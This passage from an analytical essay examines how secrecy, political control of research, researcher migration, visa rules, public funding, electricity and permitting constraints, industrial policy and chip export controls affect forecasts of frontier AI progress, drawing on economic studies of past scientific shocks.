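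University researchers have lost more, because they can't improve on methods they don't know about. Stanford researchers developed FlashAttention, a faster way to run Transformers, in 2022 and direct preference optimisation, a simpler way to train models on human preferences, in 2023. Both improved on methods that companies had published, and both became widely used.

The damage from secrecy is hard to find in the data. METR's assumed growth rate for the software level in January 2026 is near the top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although companies had been secretive for about three years by then. But those companies also hired many more researchers and bought far more chips, so θ may have fallen while S kept growing quickly.

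Forecasts already account for most of this secrecy, as they do for California's rules on non-competes. They would need a new value of θ if companies also stopped releasing open-weight models, if a government banned such releases, or if companies went back to publishing. Fist and his co-authors recommend that companies voluntarily disclose more about the general science of AI, but oppose a legal requirement. Less publication also makes forecasting harder, because outsiders have to estimate S without knowing how companies train their models.

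### Political control of research

In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled or froze thousands of research grants. It froze more than $2 billion for Harvard after the university rejected the administration's demands about governance, hiring and admissions. A federal judge ruled in September that the freeze was unlawful. An executive order in August 2025 told agencies to have political appointees review new grants.

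These decisions reduce researchers' freedom to choose questions, but they have little direct effect on a forecast for the next few years. The leading AI companies pay for their own research, and the administration treated AI as a priority while it cut other fields. The effects on AI would come later, because universities would train fewer doctoral students and unfashionable ideas would go unfunded.

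Political control of universities is an even weaker guide to frontier AI in China, where companies also lead. China's academic freedom score was below 0.25 in 2021, among the lowest of any major scientific country. But at DeepSeek, which is financed by a hedge fund, researchers chose their own ideas and could use the company's computing cluster without asking permission, according to a 2024 interview with its founder, Liang Wenfeng. A forecaster who put the national score into θ would miss the considerable freedom that some companies allow.

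### The case for closed, directed teams

Nearly all of the most capable AI models of recent years have come from companies that keep their methods secret and concentrate their compute on a few projects. On this evidence, managers' control over research may help more than it hurts.

Murray and colleagues describe a model by Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein that explains when it is worth controlling researchers' choices. An idea has to pass through several stages before it becomes a product. At each stage, a researcher can follow the practical approach or another that may interest them more. Universities let researchers choose, while companies insist on the practical approach and have to pay more because researchers dislike losing the choice.

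Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product needs two more stages and that the practical approach succeeds half the time at each. Half of all researchers would choose that approach anyway, and the other half would need an extra $200,000 to accept being made to use it. Nobody, including the researchers, knows in advance who will be in which half. If a university, which lets researchers choose their approach, pays $50,000 per stage, a company that requires the practical one must pay $150,000. The table gives the expected payoff, assuming that the second stage goes to whichever of the two would do better at it.

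| | Free researcher | Directed researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Second stage, product worth $1 million | $200,000 | $350,000 |
| First stage, product worth $1 million | $37,500 | $25,000 |
| Second stage, product worth $10 million | $2,450,000 | $4,850,000 |
| First stage, product worth $10 million | $1,162,500 | $2,275,000 |

With the $1 million product, freedom is better at the first stage, when the reward is still distant and uncertain, and direction is better at the second. With the $10 million product, direction is better at both stages. By the same reasoning, companies would direct research at ever earlier stages as AI became more valuable, which is roughly what they have done.

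The simplest version of the model assumes that a researcher who ignores the practical approach discovers nothing useful. Murray and colleagues point out that such a researcher may start a new line of research, which makes freedom more valuable. Their results support this, since new lines of research accounted for most of the gain from easier access to mice. A company may also undervalue a new line if its rivals would profit from it.

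Closed companies also had far more compute than universities, so their success doesn't show that directing research raises θ. A wealthy company could beat every university even if its researchers made fewer discoveries per chip. A fair test would compare free and directed teams with equal budgets, but nobody has run one at the scale of frontier AI.

An organization can keep secrets from outsiders and still let its own researchers share their work. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer resisted the army's wish to keep each group ignorant of the others' work, and held a weekly meeting where scientists discussed the whole project. A large AI company can similarly give its staff access to colleagues' unpublished results, along with more compute than any university owns. Many researchers who move from a university to such a company are less free to publish but can use more of other people's results.

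Research freedom could matter more if current methods stopped improving. Managers can direct research well when a company knows what to scale up, and a forecast for 2028 can reasonably assume that companies do. Progress in the late 2030s may depend on an idea that no manager would approve today, so a forecast for that period is more sensitive to whether anyone with enough compute is free to try it.

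## Migration of researchers

Researchers who want to work on frontier models have to join one of the few companies with enough compute to train them, and many have to move to another country to do so.

When a researcher moves, the host country gains one and the home country loses one, so the number of researchers in the world stays the same. Migration therefore affects world output in only two ways. The researcher may become more productive, for example because of better colleagues or equipment. Colleagues in the host country also gain contact with someone who could help them, while colleagues in the home country lose it.

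Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chemist would write 10 papers in ten years at home and 13 abroad. If she moves, her new colleagues write 5 more papers in total and her old colleagues write 2 fewer. The host country gains 18 papers, the home country loses 12 and the world gains 6. Most studies of migration count only what happens in the host country, so a forecaster who used their results directly in a model of the world frontier would overestimate the effect.

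### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

In April 1933, 67 days after the Nazis took power in Germany, a new law removed Jews from the civil service, including university posts. The government extended the dismissals to Austria in 1938. By 1941 universities in the two countries had dismissed 93 chemists, 17 per cent of their chemistry professors, according to *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013).

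In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the loss of scientists with bomb damage to university buildings in the Second World War. In the short run, losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's research output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 per cent of its buildings and equipment lowered it by 0.05. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the loss of scientists still reduced their output in the long run. Losing star scientists did the most harm.

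Moser, Voena and Waldinger summarise work by Waldinger, who found that doctoral students suffered when their professors left but that the remaining professors did not become less productive. The departments declined because they hired weaker replacements. On this evidence, a strong group matters mainly because it trains and attracts the next strong group, and this effect takes years to show up in output.

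Laboratories in the 1930s cost very little compared with the data centres that frontier AI needs, so the four-to-one ratio between the effects of losing people and losing buildings probably doesn't apply to AI. Losing researchers may still do longer-lasting damage than losing equipment, since a company can replace lost chips much faster than a university can rebuild a department.

### Émigré chemists in the United States

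Twenty-six of the dismissed chemists found professional work in the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger sorted American patents from 1920 to 1970 into 166 technology classes. Émigrés held patents in 60 of these classes. In the remaining 106, other German or Austrian chemists held patents but émigrés did not. After 1933, patents by American inventors grew 31 per cent more in the émigrés' classes than in the others.

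The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. The researchers therefore also made an estimate based on the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, because those chemists had not chosen their subjects with American prospects in mind. This raised the estimate from 31 to 71 per cent. One explanation for the increase is that the émigrés ended up in less promising fields. Britain hired many of the most prominent refugees first, and the chemical company DuPont rejected the biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish. The higher estimate falls noticeably when the researchers allow for each class's earlier trend, so 31 per cent may be closer to the truth.

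The growth came from new inventors, not from established American inventors in these fields becoming more productive. Most of the new inventors had never patented in any of the 166 classes, so they had not just moved from one area of chemistry to another. The émigrés' co-inventors became active mainly after 1940, several years after the first arrivals.

### Scientists who never came

The United States passed laws in 1921 and 1924 that set quotas and sharply cut immigration from eastern and southern Europe. Students and professors were exempt, but *Immigration and Innovation* (Moser, Parsa and San, 2025) estimates from the biographies of 82,094 American scientists that the country still lost 1,164 eastern and southern European scientists, more than half of whom would have come as students. Laws that declare a nationality unwelcome seem to deter even the people they exempt.

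After the 1924 immigration quotas, American scientists produced 30 per cent fewer patents in the fields where eastern and southern Europeans had been strong, compared with other fields. Canada had no such quotas, and Canadian patents in the same fields did not fall, so the American decline was probably not due to those fields running out of ideas.

The missing scientists' own patents would have accounted for only about 6 per cent of the shortfall. Moser, Parsa and San attribute most of the rest to lost contact. They cite the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. American officials refused him a re-entry visa in 1954, and he could not return until 1963. Over those years the American share of his new co-authors fell from 60 to 24 per cent.

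This very large multiplier implies that each of the 568 missing physical scientists would have led to about 36 patents by other people by 1950. Some Americans probably moved into other fields, which would raise output in the comparison group and make the gap look larger than the national loss. The world lost less than the United States because some of the missing scientists worked elsewhere, including at the Technion in Haifa. The study also found that established American scientists became less productive when immigrants stopped coming, whereas the arrival of the émigré chemists did not make established inventors more productive.

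### Soviet mathematicians and a fixed number of jobs

The collapse of the Soviet Union produced the clearest case of newcomers displacing local researchers. For decades the Soviet authorities had restricted contact with foreign scientists, and Soviet mathematicians had specialised in different subjects from Americans. After 1992 more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. The statistician Persi Diaconis, who had spent twenty years on a problem that Soviet mathematicians knew a good deal about, told the *New York Times*, "It was a whole new world I had access to."

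Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), compared Americans who worked on the same subjects as the Soviets with those who did not. The quarter of Americans with the most overlap published 4,015 papers a year between 1992 and 1999, compared with the 5,062 predicted from their earlier careers. Many moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing.

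The Soviet émigrés were excellent, and by 2008 had published on average 20 more papers each than the Americans. But their papers only replaced ones that Americans would otherwise have published. Borjas and Doran predicted that American mathematicians would have produced about 9,480 papers a year without the Soviets. The two groups together published about 9,250, a difference that could be due to chance. Citations rose slightly, so the quality of the work may have improved a little, but this rise could also be due to chance.

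Borjas and Doran attribute the displacement to the number of jobs hardly changing. American mathematics departments that award doctorates employed 6,008 full-time staff with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, and the leading 82 departments shrank. A Soviet mathematician who got a post therefore usually took one that would have gone to an American. Journal space was also limited, which caused some competition even in countries that few émigrés moved to.

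The study provides little evidence about world output. Soviet science was losing its funding, so some of the émigrés might have stopped doing research if they had stayed, and the papers that displaced Americans would have written might have led to discoveries that nobody made.

### The visa lottery

The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled temporary workers. Together, companies can get up to 65,000 new ones a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. When companies apply for more, the government holds a lottery. The lottery is an unusually good natural experiment because luck decides which companies get the workers they asked for.

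Doran, Gelber and Isen (2021), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, studied the H-1B visa lotteries for fiscal years 2006 and 2007. A company that won an extra visa employed about 1.5 fewer other workers, and the visa had no significant effect on its patents. Companies that hire many H-1B workers do grow faster and patent more, but on this evidence they would have done so without the extra visas.

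*The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan, Morales and colleagues, 2025) found that each extra win in the April 2007 H-1B visa lottery raised a company's total employment by 0.83 workers, with no clear loss of jobs for American-born graduates. Companies whose applications all won were also 2.5 percentage points more likely to survive than those whose applications all lost. The pattern was similar in the 2020 lotteries.

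The earlier lotteries covered only applications that arrived on the day the limit was reached, from about 2,750 companies, while the April 2007 lottery covered nearly all new applicants, about 20,000 companies. Mahajan and colleagues also found that each win added only 0.3 college-educated immigrants to the company, partly because losing companies could hire foreigners in other ways. A study that assumes each win adds one immigrant will therefore misjudge how many other workers each immigrant displaced.

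We can learn little about frontier research from either study. Most H-1B workers in the lotteries that Doran and colleagues studied were in "systems analysis and programming", and they were paid more like computer support staff than software engineers. The main results of Mahajan and colleagues concern employment, revenue and survival.

Lotteries also can't show what happens to the whole economy when the visa limit changes. In the model in *Skilled Immigration Frictions as a Barrier for Young Firms* (2024), removing the main visa restrictions raises average productivity, mostly because more young companies start and survive and older, less productive ones close. Companies that can't get visas may also hire the same people abroad, in which case the country loses workers but the companies keep them. Britta Glennon found that American multinationals responded to H-1B limits by expanding their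 foreign branches, especially in Canada, India and China.

### Immigrant inventors

The average visa holder differs greatly from the average inventor. *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States* (Bernstein, Diamond and colleagues, 2022) identifies immigrants by the age at which they received a Social Security number. It finds that people who came to the country at 20 or older made up 16 per cent of American inventors between 1990 and 2016 and produced 23 per cent of patents.

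Researchers have measured immigrant inventors' influence on colleagues by looking at inventors who died early. Co-inventors' patents fell by about 9 per cent after the death of an American-born inventor and by about 16 per cent after the death of an immigrant, according to Kermani and McQuade (2025), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration*. Counting this influence, Bernstein and colleagues attribute 32 per cent of American innovation to immigrants. The country might have lost less than that without them, because Americans might have filled some of the same jobs and found other collaborators. The loss to the world would have been smaller still, since many of the immigrants would have invented things at home.

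*The Global Race for Talent* (Prato, 2025) comes closest to measuring the worldwide effect, because it uses European patent data that track inventors moving in both directions between the European Union and the United States. Inventors who moved applied for 33 per cent more patents a year than similar inventors who stayed. Co-inventors they left behind applied for 16 per cent more, probably because the migrants kept working with them and passed on what they learned. People tend to move when a good job comes up, so part of the 33 per cent may come from careers that were already improving.

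Prato then built a model of the two economies, in which ending migration between them would lower long-run growth in both by 6 per cent, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Doubling the H-1B programme would raise it by 4 per cent. A European tax cut that brought enough inventors home to end the brain drain would raise European productivity growth for 25 years. It would lower growth after that, because inventors would learn less from each other and fewer ideas would come from America. Migration changes the growth rate permanently in this model, but if ideas get harder to find, as Jones argues, the gain would be a one-off rise in the level of technology.

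### What was scarce

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in what limited research in each field at the time. American mathematics had a fixed number of university posts, so newcomers took jobs from people already there. Chemistry was expanding, and the émigrés drew new people into it. AI companies have been hiring quickly, so they look more like chemistry, but their researchers also compete for compute, much as mathematicians competed for posts. If a company hires 10 per cent more people without buying more chips, each person can run fewer experiments.

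The studies also cover very different people. The chemists were professors, and inventors with American patents are a select group, whereas most H-1B workers do ordinary programming. A visa rule that changed the number of foreign programmers by tens of thousands could therefore have little effect on the frontier, while one that kept out a hundred exceptional researchers could have a noticeable effect.

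### Where AI researchers train and work

The best-known count of AI researchers comes from MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It classified researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, by where they took their first degree and where they worked. The share who took their first degree in China rose from 29 per cent in 2019 to 47 per cent in 2022. Over the same period, the share working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 per cent, and the share working in China rose from 11 to 28 per cent. Among researchers with the most highly rated papers, about the top 2 per cent of the field, 57 per cent still worked in the United States and 12 per cent in China.

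These counts cover people who publish, and the leading companies have published much less since 2022, so the counts may be a poor guide to who now trains the best models. Hiring announcements give limited evidence. When Meta set up a superintelligence laboratory in mid-2025, all eleven researchers it named were immigrants, and seven of them came from China.

Most of the Chinese researchers who were already in the United States have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, and 87 of them still did in 2025. Some prominent researchers have gone back, including Wu Yonghui, who left Google in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent. Prato's results suggest that such researchers probably take a good deal of knowledge with them.

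China also depends less on returning researchers than it used to. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China. If DeepSeek is typical, American visa rules have less influence on Chinese laboratories than they would have had ten years ago.

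### Visas and recruitment since 2025

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications for workers outside the United States, to last twelve months unless he extended it. The government later clarified that people already in the country, such as foreign graduates of American universities, could switch to an H-1B without paying the fee. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld the fee against a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce. Since the spring 2026 H-1B lottery, a separate rule has given better-paid jobs a higher chance of being selected.

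The $100,000 H-1B fee and the new visa lottery matter less for frontier AI than they seem to. A company that pays a researcher millions a year can easily afford the fee, and the lottery favours well-paid people. Exceptional researchers can also apply for other visas, such as the O-1. The fee is a much bigger problem for universities and small companies, which hire researchers before they become exceptional.

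The larger risk may be that fewer students come. In a survey by the Institute of International Education, American colleges reported 17 per cent fewer new international students in autumn 2025 than a year earlier. Delays in visa interviews, travel bans and threats to revoke Chinese students' visas probably all contributed. The 1920s quotas suggest that students can stay away even when the rules allow them in.

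Other countries have tried to benefit. In October 2025 China began offering young science and technology graduates a K visa that doesn't require an employer to sponsor them, although the government said little at first about who would qualify. The visa doesn't affect Chinese citizens abroad, who can return without one. The European Commission launched Choose Europe for Science in May 2025, with €500 million for 2025 to 2027, and Britain announced a £54 million fund to attract researchers and their teams.

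These sums are small compared with what AI companies spend, and Europe has far less compute than the United States. A researcher who left a leading American company for a European university would probably contribute less to frontier AI, even if Europe gained. European schemes may do more for AI if they keep people in research who would otherwise leave it.

### Headcount and research productivity

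Migration can affect two terms in the idea production function, L and θ. The number of researchers goes into L, which has an exponent of only about 0.2 in METR's equation, so losing researchers of average ability has little effect. If exceptional researchers also make everyone around them more productive, losing them lowers θ too, and θ has no such exponent.

The table shows what this means for the leading company, using hypothetical losses and the middle of METR's ranges. It leaves out the effect on AI systems that do research.

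| Change | Term | Eventual delay in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Loses 20% of its researchers, all of average ability | L | About 12 days |
| Loses 2% of its researchers, all of average ability | L | About 1 day |
| Loses 2% of its researchers, and everyone else becomes 10% less productive | L and θ | About 4 weeks |

The 10 per cent figure is close to what Kermani and McQuade report for co-inventors after a death. It is probably too high for a whole company, because most employees would never have worked with the people who left. The first two delays would be longer if labour matters more than METR assumes, which economists dispute.

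If visa rules cut the growth in researchers from METR's assumed 100 per cent a year to 50 per cent, the company would be about four weeks behind the forecast after three years, and the gap would keep growing for as long as hiring stayed slow.

These delays apply to a single company. If its researchers move to a close competitor, the frontier may hardly slow down. The effect on worldwide progress depends on whether they have less compute or weaker colleagues in their new jobs, and whether they stay in touch with their old company.

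### When AI systems do the research

AI agents already do part of the work of AI research, but METR's equation suggests that this doesn't make researchers' visas less important. Even if AI does 90 per cent of research tasks, losing a fifth of the researchers leaves a fifth less human labour for the other tasks, and research output still falls by about 5 per cent. With more automation, the same loss causes a shorter delay, but only because progress is faster. The equation breaks down at full automation, when no researchers are needed.

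In METR's equation, the share of tasks that AI does not depend on the number of people. But a company that lost staff could give more of their work to agents and accept somewhat worse results, so the true loss is probably smaller than 5 per cent.

The effect of agents on the importance of exceptional researchers is harder to predict. A company can keep some of what a departing researcher knew by giving agents its code, experiment records and internal discussions. Agents also don't need visas or resign to join a competitor. But if agents run the experiments and people only decide what to try, one exceptional researcher could direct thousands of agents. Losing that person would then matter more than it does today, until AI systems could choose research directions equally well.

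The timing of automation may matter more than either argument. A student who decided in 2025 not to start a doctorate in the United States would have finished around 2030 or 2031. If AI automates most AI research before then, as the AI Futures Project expects, that decision will have almost no effect on when automation happens. If automation takes until the late 2030s, the missing students would have been among the people working on it.

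## State capacity: public research, electricity, permits and export controls

Governments can also affect AI progress by paying for research, approving power lines, subsidising factories and deciding who may buy chips. How well they do this depends on state capacity. Most of these effects enter a forecast through compute, C, which a capable state can raise by connecting data centres quickly or lower by enforcing limits on chip sales.

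### Public research

During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 research contracts with companies and universities on radar, penicillin and dozens of other subjects. The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat compared the places and technologies that received many of these contracts with those that received few. Those with many contracts produced more patents after the war, and the difference lasted until at least the 1970s, although the agency closed in 1947.

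Their comparison can't show how much invention rose nationwide, since some inventors may have moved to the funded places. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat also caution against applying the lessons of the war too widely, because a government at war has an agreed goal, will pay almost anything for speed and buys the product itself.

The space race is a better-identified test. NASA's budget peaked in 1966 at about $51 billion in 2021 prices, and NASA contracted out much of the work. It chose firms that were already good at it, which might have grown anyway. To get around this problem, Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list the technologies that a space programme needs, then searched for them in American patents from before 1958. This showed which industries in which counties the race would favour,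 regardless of how NASA judged their prospects.

These industries grew by 35 to 50 per cent relative to others, but they didn't become much more productive. Other industries in the same counties didn't benefit, nor did neighbouring counties. Each dollar of spending raised local output by about $0.30, compared with $0.60 to $0.80 for government spending in general, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches. An earlier draft, Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot* (2023), put the figure at $1.60, about normal by the estimates it used for comparison. The exact number is therefore doubtful, but Kantor and Whalley found no sign in either version that NASA's technology made nearby firms more productive. Whalley said in an interview, the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), that the effects were not much larger by the early 1990s, when slow-moving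 benefits should have appeared.

Kantor's explanation is that the programme sped up existing ideas and produced few new ones. It greatly advanced spaceflight, putting people on the Moon, but did little for other fields. In a forecasting model, a crash programme like this raises L and C for a chosen goal and leaves θ roughly unchanged. A government could probably speed up AI in the same way, but it would add less than NASA did to spaceflight, because companies already spend so much on AI. NASA's peak budget was about a quarter of the $200 billion a year that *GATE* uses for world spending on compute.

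The evidence for public research as a whole is more favourable. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined every major postwar change in the research budgets of five American agencies, kept those that Congress made for reasons unrelated to the economy, and tracked productivity for fifteen years after each. When non-military funding raised the government's stock of research by 1 per cent, business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2 per cent. Roughly half of this rise remained after they removed the effect of schools, roads and power systems that states built at the same time. They estimate returns of 140 to 210 per cent on non-military government research and attribute at least a fifth of postwar productivity growth to it.

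They found little evidence of lasting gains from military research, though those estimates are very imprecise. Secrecy may be part of the reason. Military funding also goes mostly to development, while non-military funding supports more basic research.

The two studies are hard to reconcile, because NASA received most of the extra money in Fieldhouse and Mertens's non-military budget changes. The benefits may have spread across the whole country, or through universities, where a comparison between manufacturing industries in different counties would miss them. Productivity may also have grown quickly in the 1960s for other reasons. Much of the 140 to 210 per cent figure may come from that one decade.

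The gains from public research funding became clear only 8 to 15 years after the budget changed, so the gains from an increase in 2027 would appear between 2035 and 2042. Such an increase hardly matters to a forecast that expects automated AI research by 2030.

Governments have also tried to support AI directly. *Innovation Policy and Inventors' Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, uses 188 national AI policies from 42 countries to compare inventors in countries that had adopted a policy with inventors in countries that had not yet done so. After adoption, AI inventors filed 9.1 per cent fewer patents than expected from the comparison group, or 37.6 per cent fewer when patents are weighted by citations. Their output still rose, but more slowly than the comparison group's.

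Liu and colleagues think that the policies encouraged riskier work. After adoption, inventors' patents had 18.8 per cent fewer close matches among the previous year's patents. Patents with few close matches were more likely to receive no citations, but also more likely to rank among the most cited. If Liu and colleagues are right, the policies may have lowered average output in exchange for a few breakthroughs. But the patents may instead have looked unusual because their inventors had missed where the field was going.

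Liu and colleagues also treat the National Robotics Initiative of 2011 as the first American AI policy, which is a stretch, and they stop counting patents in 2019, before companies had built today's language models. Even if θ did fall by 9 per cent, effective compute would end up less than a month behind a forecast that uses METR's growth rates. The study is better evidence that a national AI strategy does little for frontier AI than that it does harm.

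### Connecting data centres to power

Compute needs electricity, and governments have far more influence over electricity than over research at AI companies. A developer can order chips in one country and ship them to another, but the chips add nothing to C until their data centre has a site, a permit, a grid connection and a power supplier.

Getting electricity to data centres has become one of the main limits on AI in the United States. The insurance broker Howden estimates that since 2000, power to data centres has grown by 19 per cent a year and grid capacity by 2 per cent (Arshad, 2026, *A 'mismatch in timing'*). Demand for power hardly grew for about 25 years, and the consultant Rob Gramlich told Fortune that utilities "got out of practice on building new infrastructure". Money alone can't quickly restore that ability. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*,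 argues that the country has enough electricity for its data centres but can't get it to where they are.

Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026), an article on an investor's website, reports Berkeley Lab's count of 2,061 gigawatts of power stations and batteries waiting to connect to the American grid. Developers built only 13 per cent of the projects that applied between 2000 and 2020. Data centres have asked Oncor, a utility in Dallas, for 293 gigawatts, but its system has never carried more than 33.3.

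Most of those 293 gigawatts will never be built. Developers file requests in several places and build in one, so the queue is a poor measure of future compute, and the extra requests delay serious applicants. Texas now sorts large customers before it studies their requests, and plans to audit them in December 2026. Oncor submitted 45 gigawatts to this process, and the grid operator provisionally accepted 24 as firm demand. Competent screening of this kind could increase C without anyone generating more power.

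Other shortages cause delays too. The International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks, along with memory and advanced packaging for chips. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that Goldman Sachs expects only 50 to 60 per cent of planned data-centre capacity to come online.

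That figure doesn't justify cutting a compute forecast by 40 or 50 per cent, because a careful forecast of C already leaves out most of what developers announce. What they have built is a better check. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the capacity of specialised AI data centres, as tracked by satellite, more than tripled in 18 months, which is slightly more than doubling every year. If chips also deliver about 25 per cent more computation per unit of electricity each year, compute grows 2.6-fold a year, which is METR's assumption up to 2029. So the grid hasn't yet pushed AI compute below the path that METR assumes.

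Developers have kept up partly by bypassing the grid. Many American projects plan to burn gas on site, although the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes many of these as at an early stage. The agency estimates that such plants could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, and orders of gas turbines for data centres rose by 70 per cent in 2025. Private power makes C less dependent on the state, but it costs more, and developers must queue for turbines instead of grid connections. Howden calculates that, at current growth rates, data centres would need about 110 gigawatts of off-grid power by 2030 to hold their share of the grid at its present level, and considers that unlikely.

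If every new data centre opened six months later than forecast, C would be lower than expected by a factor of about 1.6 at any given date. At METR's growth rates, effective compute would immediately fall two to three months behind. The delay would eventually grow to about five months, because companies would also have less compute for the experiments that raise S. This delay is larger than most of those calculated above for patents, secrecy or visas.

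### Local votes

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and sided against data centres in all but one (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) describes worries about energy bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also mentions pollution.

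The worry about bills has some basis. According to Arshad, researchers at Cornell University estimated that data centres paid only 38 per cent of the infrastructure costs that their growth caused on four American grids in 2025, and that they had raised wholesale power prices by nearly 20 per cent in the southern Bay Area. A state that made data centres pay their full share might lose some investment but face fewer hostile votes, so the rule could end up raising C.

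Forty towns are a small part of the country, and a developer who loses a vote can look for another county, so each refusal probably delays a project by months rather than ending it. State governments can do much more. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, notes that Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governorship on the same night, had called on the outgoing governor to halt new projects until the legislature could pass restrictions. Texas has both Oncor's queue and Stargate, the Abilene campus that will train models for OpenAI and draw about 1.2 gigawatts. A moratorium there would affect C far more than all 41 local measures together.

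### What is scarce in each place

China builds electricity supply much faster. *Power capacity hits 4b kW on green push* (China Daily, 2026) reports that China's generating capacity reached 4.01 terawatts in May 2026, more than that of the United States, the European Union, India, Japan and Russia combined. The table below gives growth rates for 2010 to 2025 from *Chinas Stromerzeugungskapazität übersteigt erstmals vier Terawatt* (2026), published by another state outlet. The rate for the United States is close to Howden's, which is some reassurance about the official figures.

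| Place | Growth in generating capacity, 2010–2025 | What most limits AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.7% a year | Grid connections, equipment and local consent |
| China | 9.7% a year | Access to advanced chips |
| European Union | 3.2% a year | Grid connections and investment |
| Gulf states | No comparable figure; Abu Dhabi plans a 5-gigawatt AI campus | American permission to import chips |

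These numbers somewhat overstate how much power China can reliably generate. Wind and solar made up almost half of its capacity in June 2026, according to figures in Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026), and solar panels produce nothing at night. But the rest of its capacity came to about 2.1 terawatts, a third more than its record demand of 1.55 terawatts, set in July. China seems to have power to spare for data centres.

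The European Union's average hides very different local conditions. Ireland attracted so many data centres that they use more than a fifth of its electricity, and its grid operator effectively stopped accepting new ones around Dublin for several years. The Gulf governments have money, energy and few obstacles to building. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi and a plan to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS. Abu Dhabi still needs American consent to fill the campus with chips.

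State capacity therefore raises C only where it relieves the shortage that is limiting compute. Another power station adds little in China while chips are short, and Virginia gains little from more chips until they can be connected to the grid. In a model of the frontier, the ability of American utilities and local governments to connect data centres probably matters more than a general ranking of governments.

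### Industrial policy and chip factories

Governments that are short of chips can try to build a chip industry. The best-known precedent for targeting a few industries is South Korea's drive into heavy industry and chemicals from 1973 to 1979. The government directed cheap credit and other help to steel, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and a few other sectors, largely because it feared that American troops would leave. The drive ended after President Park Chung-hee was assassinated.

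The economist Nathan Lane used this abrupt start and end to compare the targeted industries with other manufacturing. The targeted industries expanded faster during the drive and stayed ahead after the support stopped. Industries that bought their products also gained. As in the studies of patents, the comparison can't measure how much the whole country gained. South Korea was also still catching up, which is when directed investment works best, according to distance-to-frontier theory.

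Catching up can affect the technological frontier decades later. Korean companies now make much of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Rhodium Group's early 2025 analysis *Silent Saboteurs* describes Huawei's AI processors as wholly dependent on imports of this memory. Nobody has shown that the 1970s policy caused Korea's position in memory. Samsung entered the memory business in 1983, after the policy had ended, but it had grown as an electronics company under that policy.

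In 2022, the United States passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which set aside $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories and created a tax credit. China has put close to $100 billion into its own chip industry through a state fund, according to CNAS. The American subsidies take time to work. The Taiwanese company TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, before the Act, and reached large-scale production there at the end of 2024.

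Even then, a factory in Arizona adds to the world's compute only to the extent that TSMC would not otherwise have built the same capacity in Taiwan. The subsidy may matter to a forecast mainly as insurance. A blockade of Taiwan would cut C drastically, and each factory elsewhere would make the cut smaller. A forecast needs a range of scenarios, rather than a single projected path for C, to show this benefit.

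The Chinese subsidies have a different purpose, since they replace supplies that the United States is trying to cut off.

### Limits on chip exports

In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China and restricted sales of the equipment used to make them. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips that met the limits, and the United States banned those a year later. It added controls on high-bandwidth memory in 2024. The stated aim was to keep China from building AI systems with military uses.

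In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control the supply of advanced AI chips worldwide. Its rule, usually called the diffusion rule, sorted countries into three tiers, as Rhodium Group explains. Eighteen close partners could buy freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing, and the rest faced caps and conditions. Large American cloud companies had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States.

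The Trump administration withdrew the January 2025 AI diffusion rule that May, before companies had to comply, and announced AI deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia the same week. The rule's basic allowance for a middle-tier country would have been about 50,000 top-end chips over three years, while the Emirati plan was for about 500,000 a year. A projection of Gulf compute based on the rule would have been badly wrong within four months.

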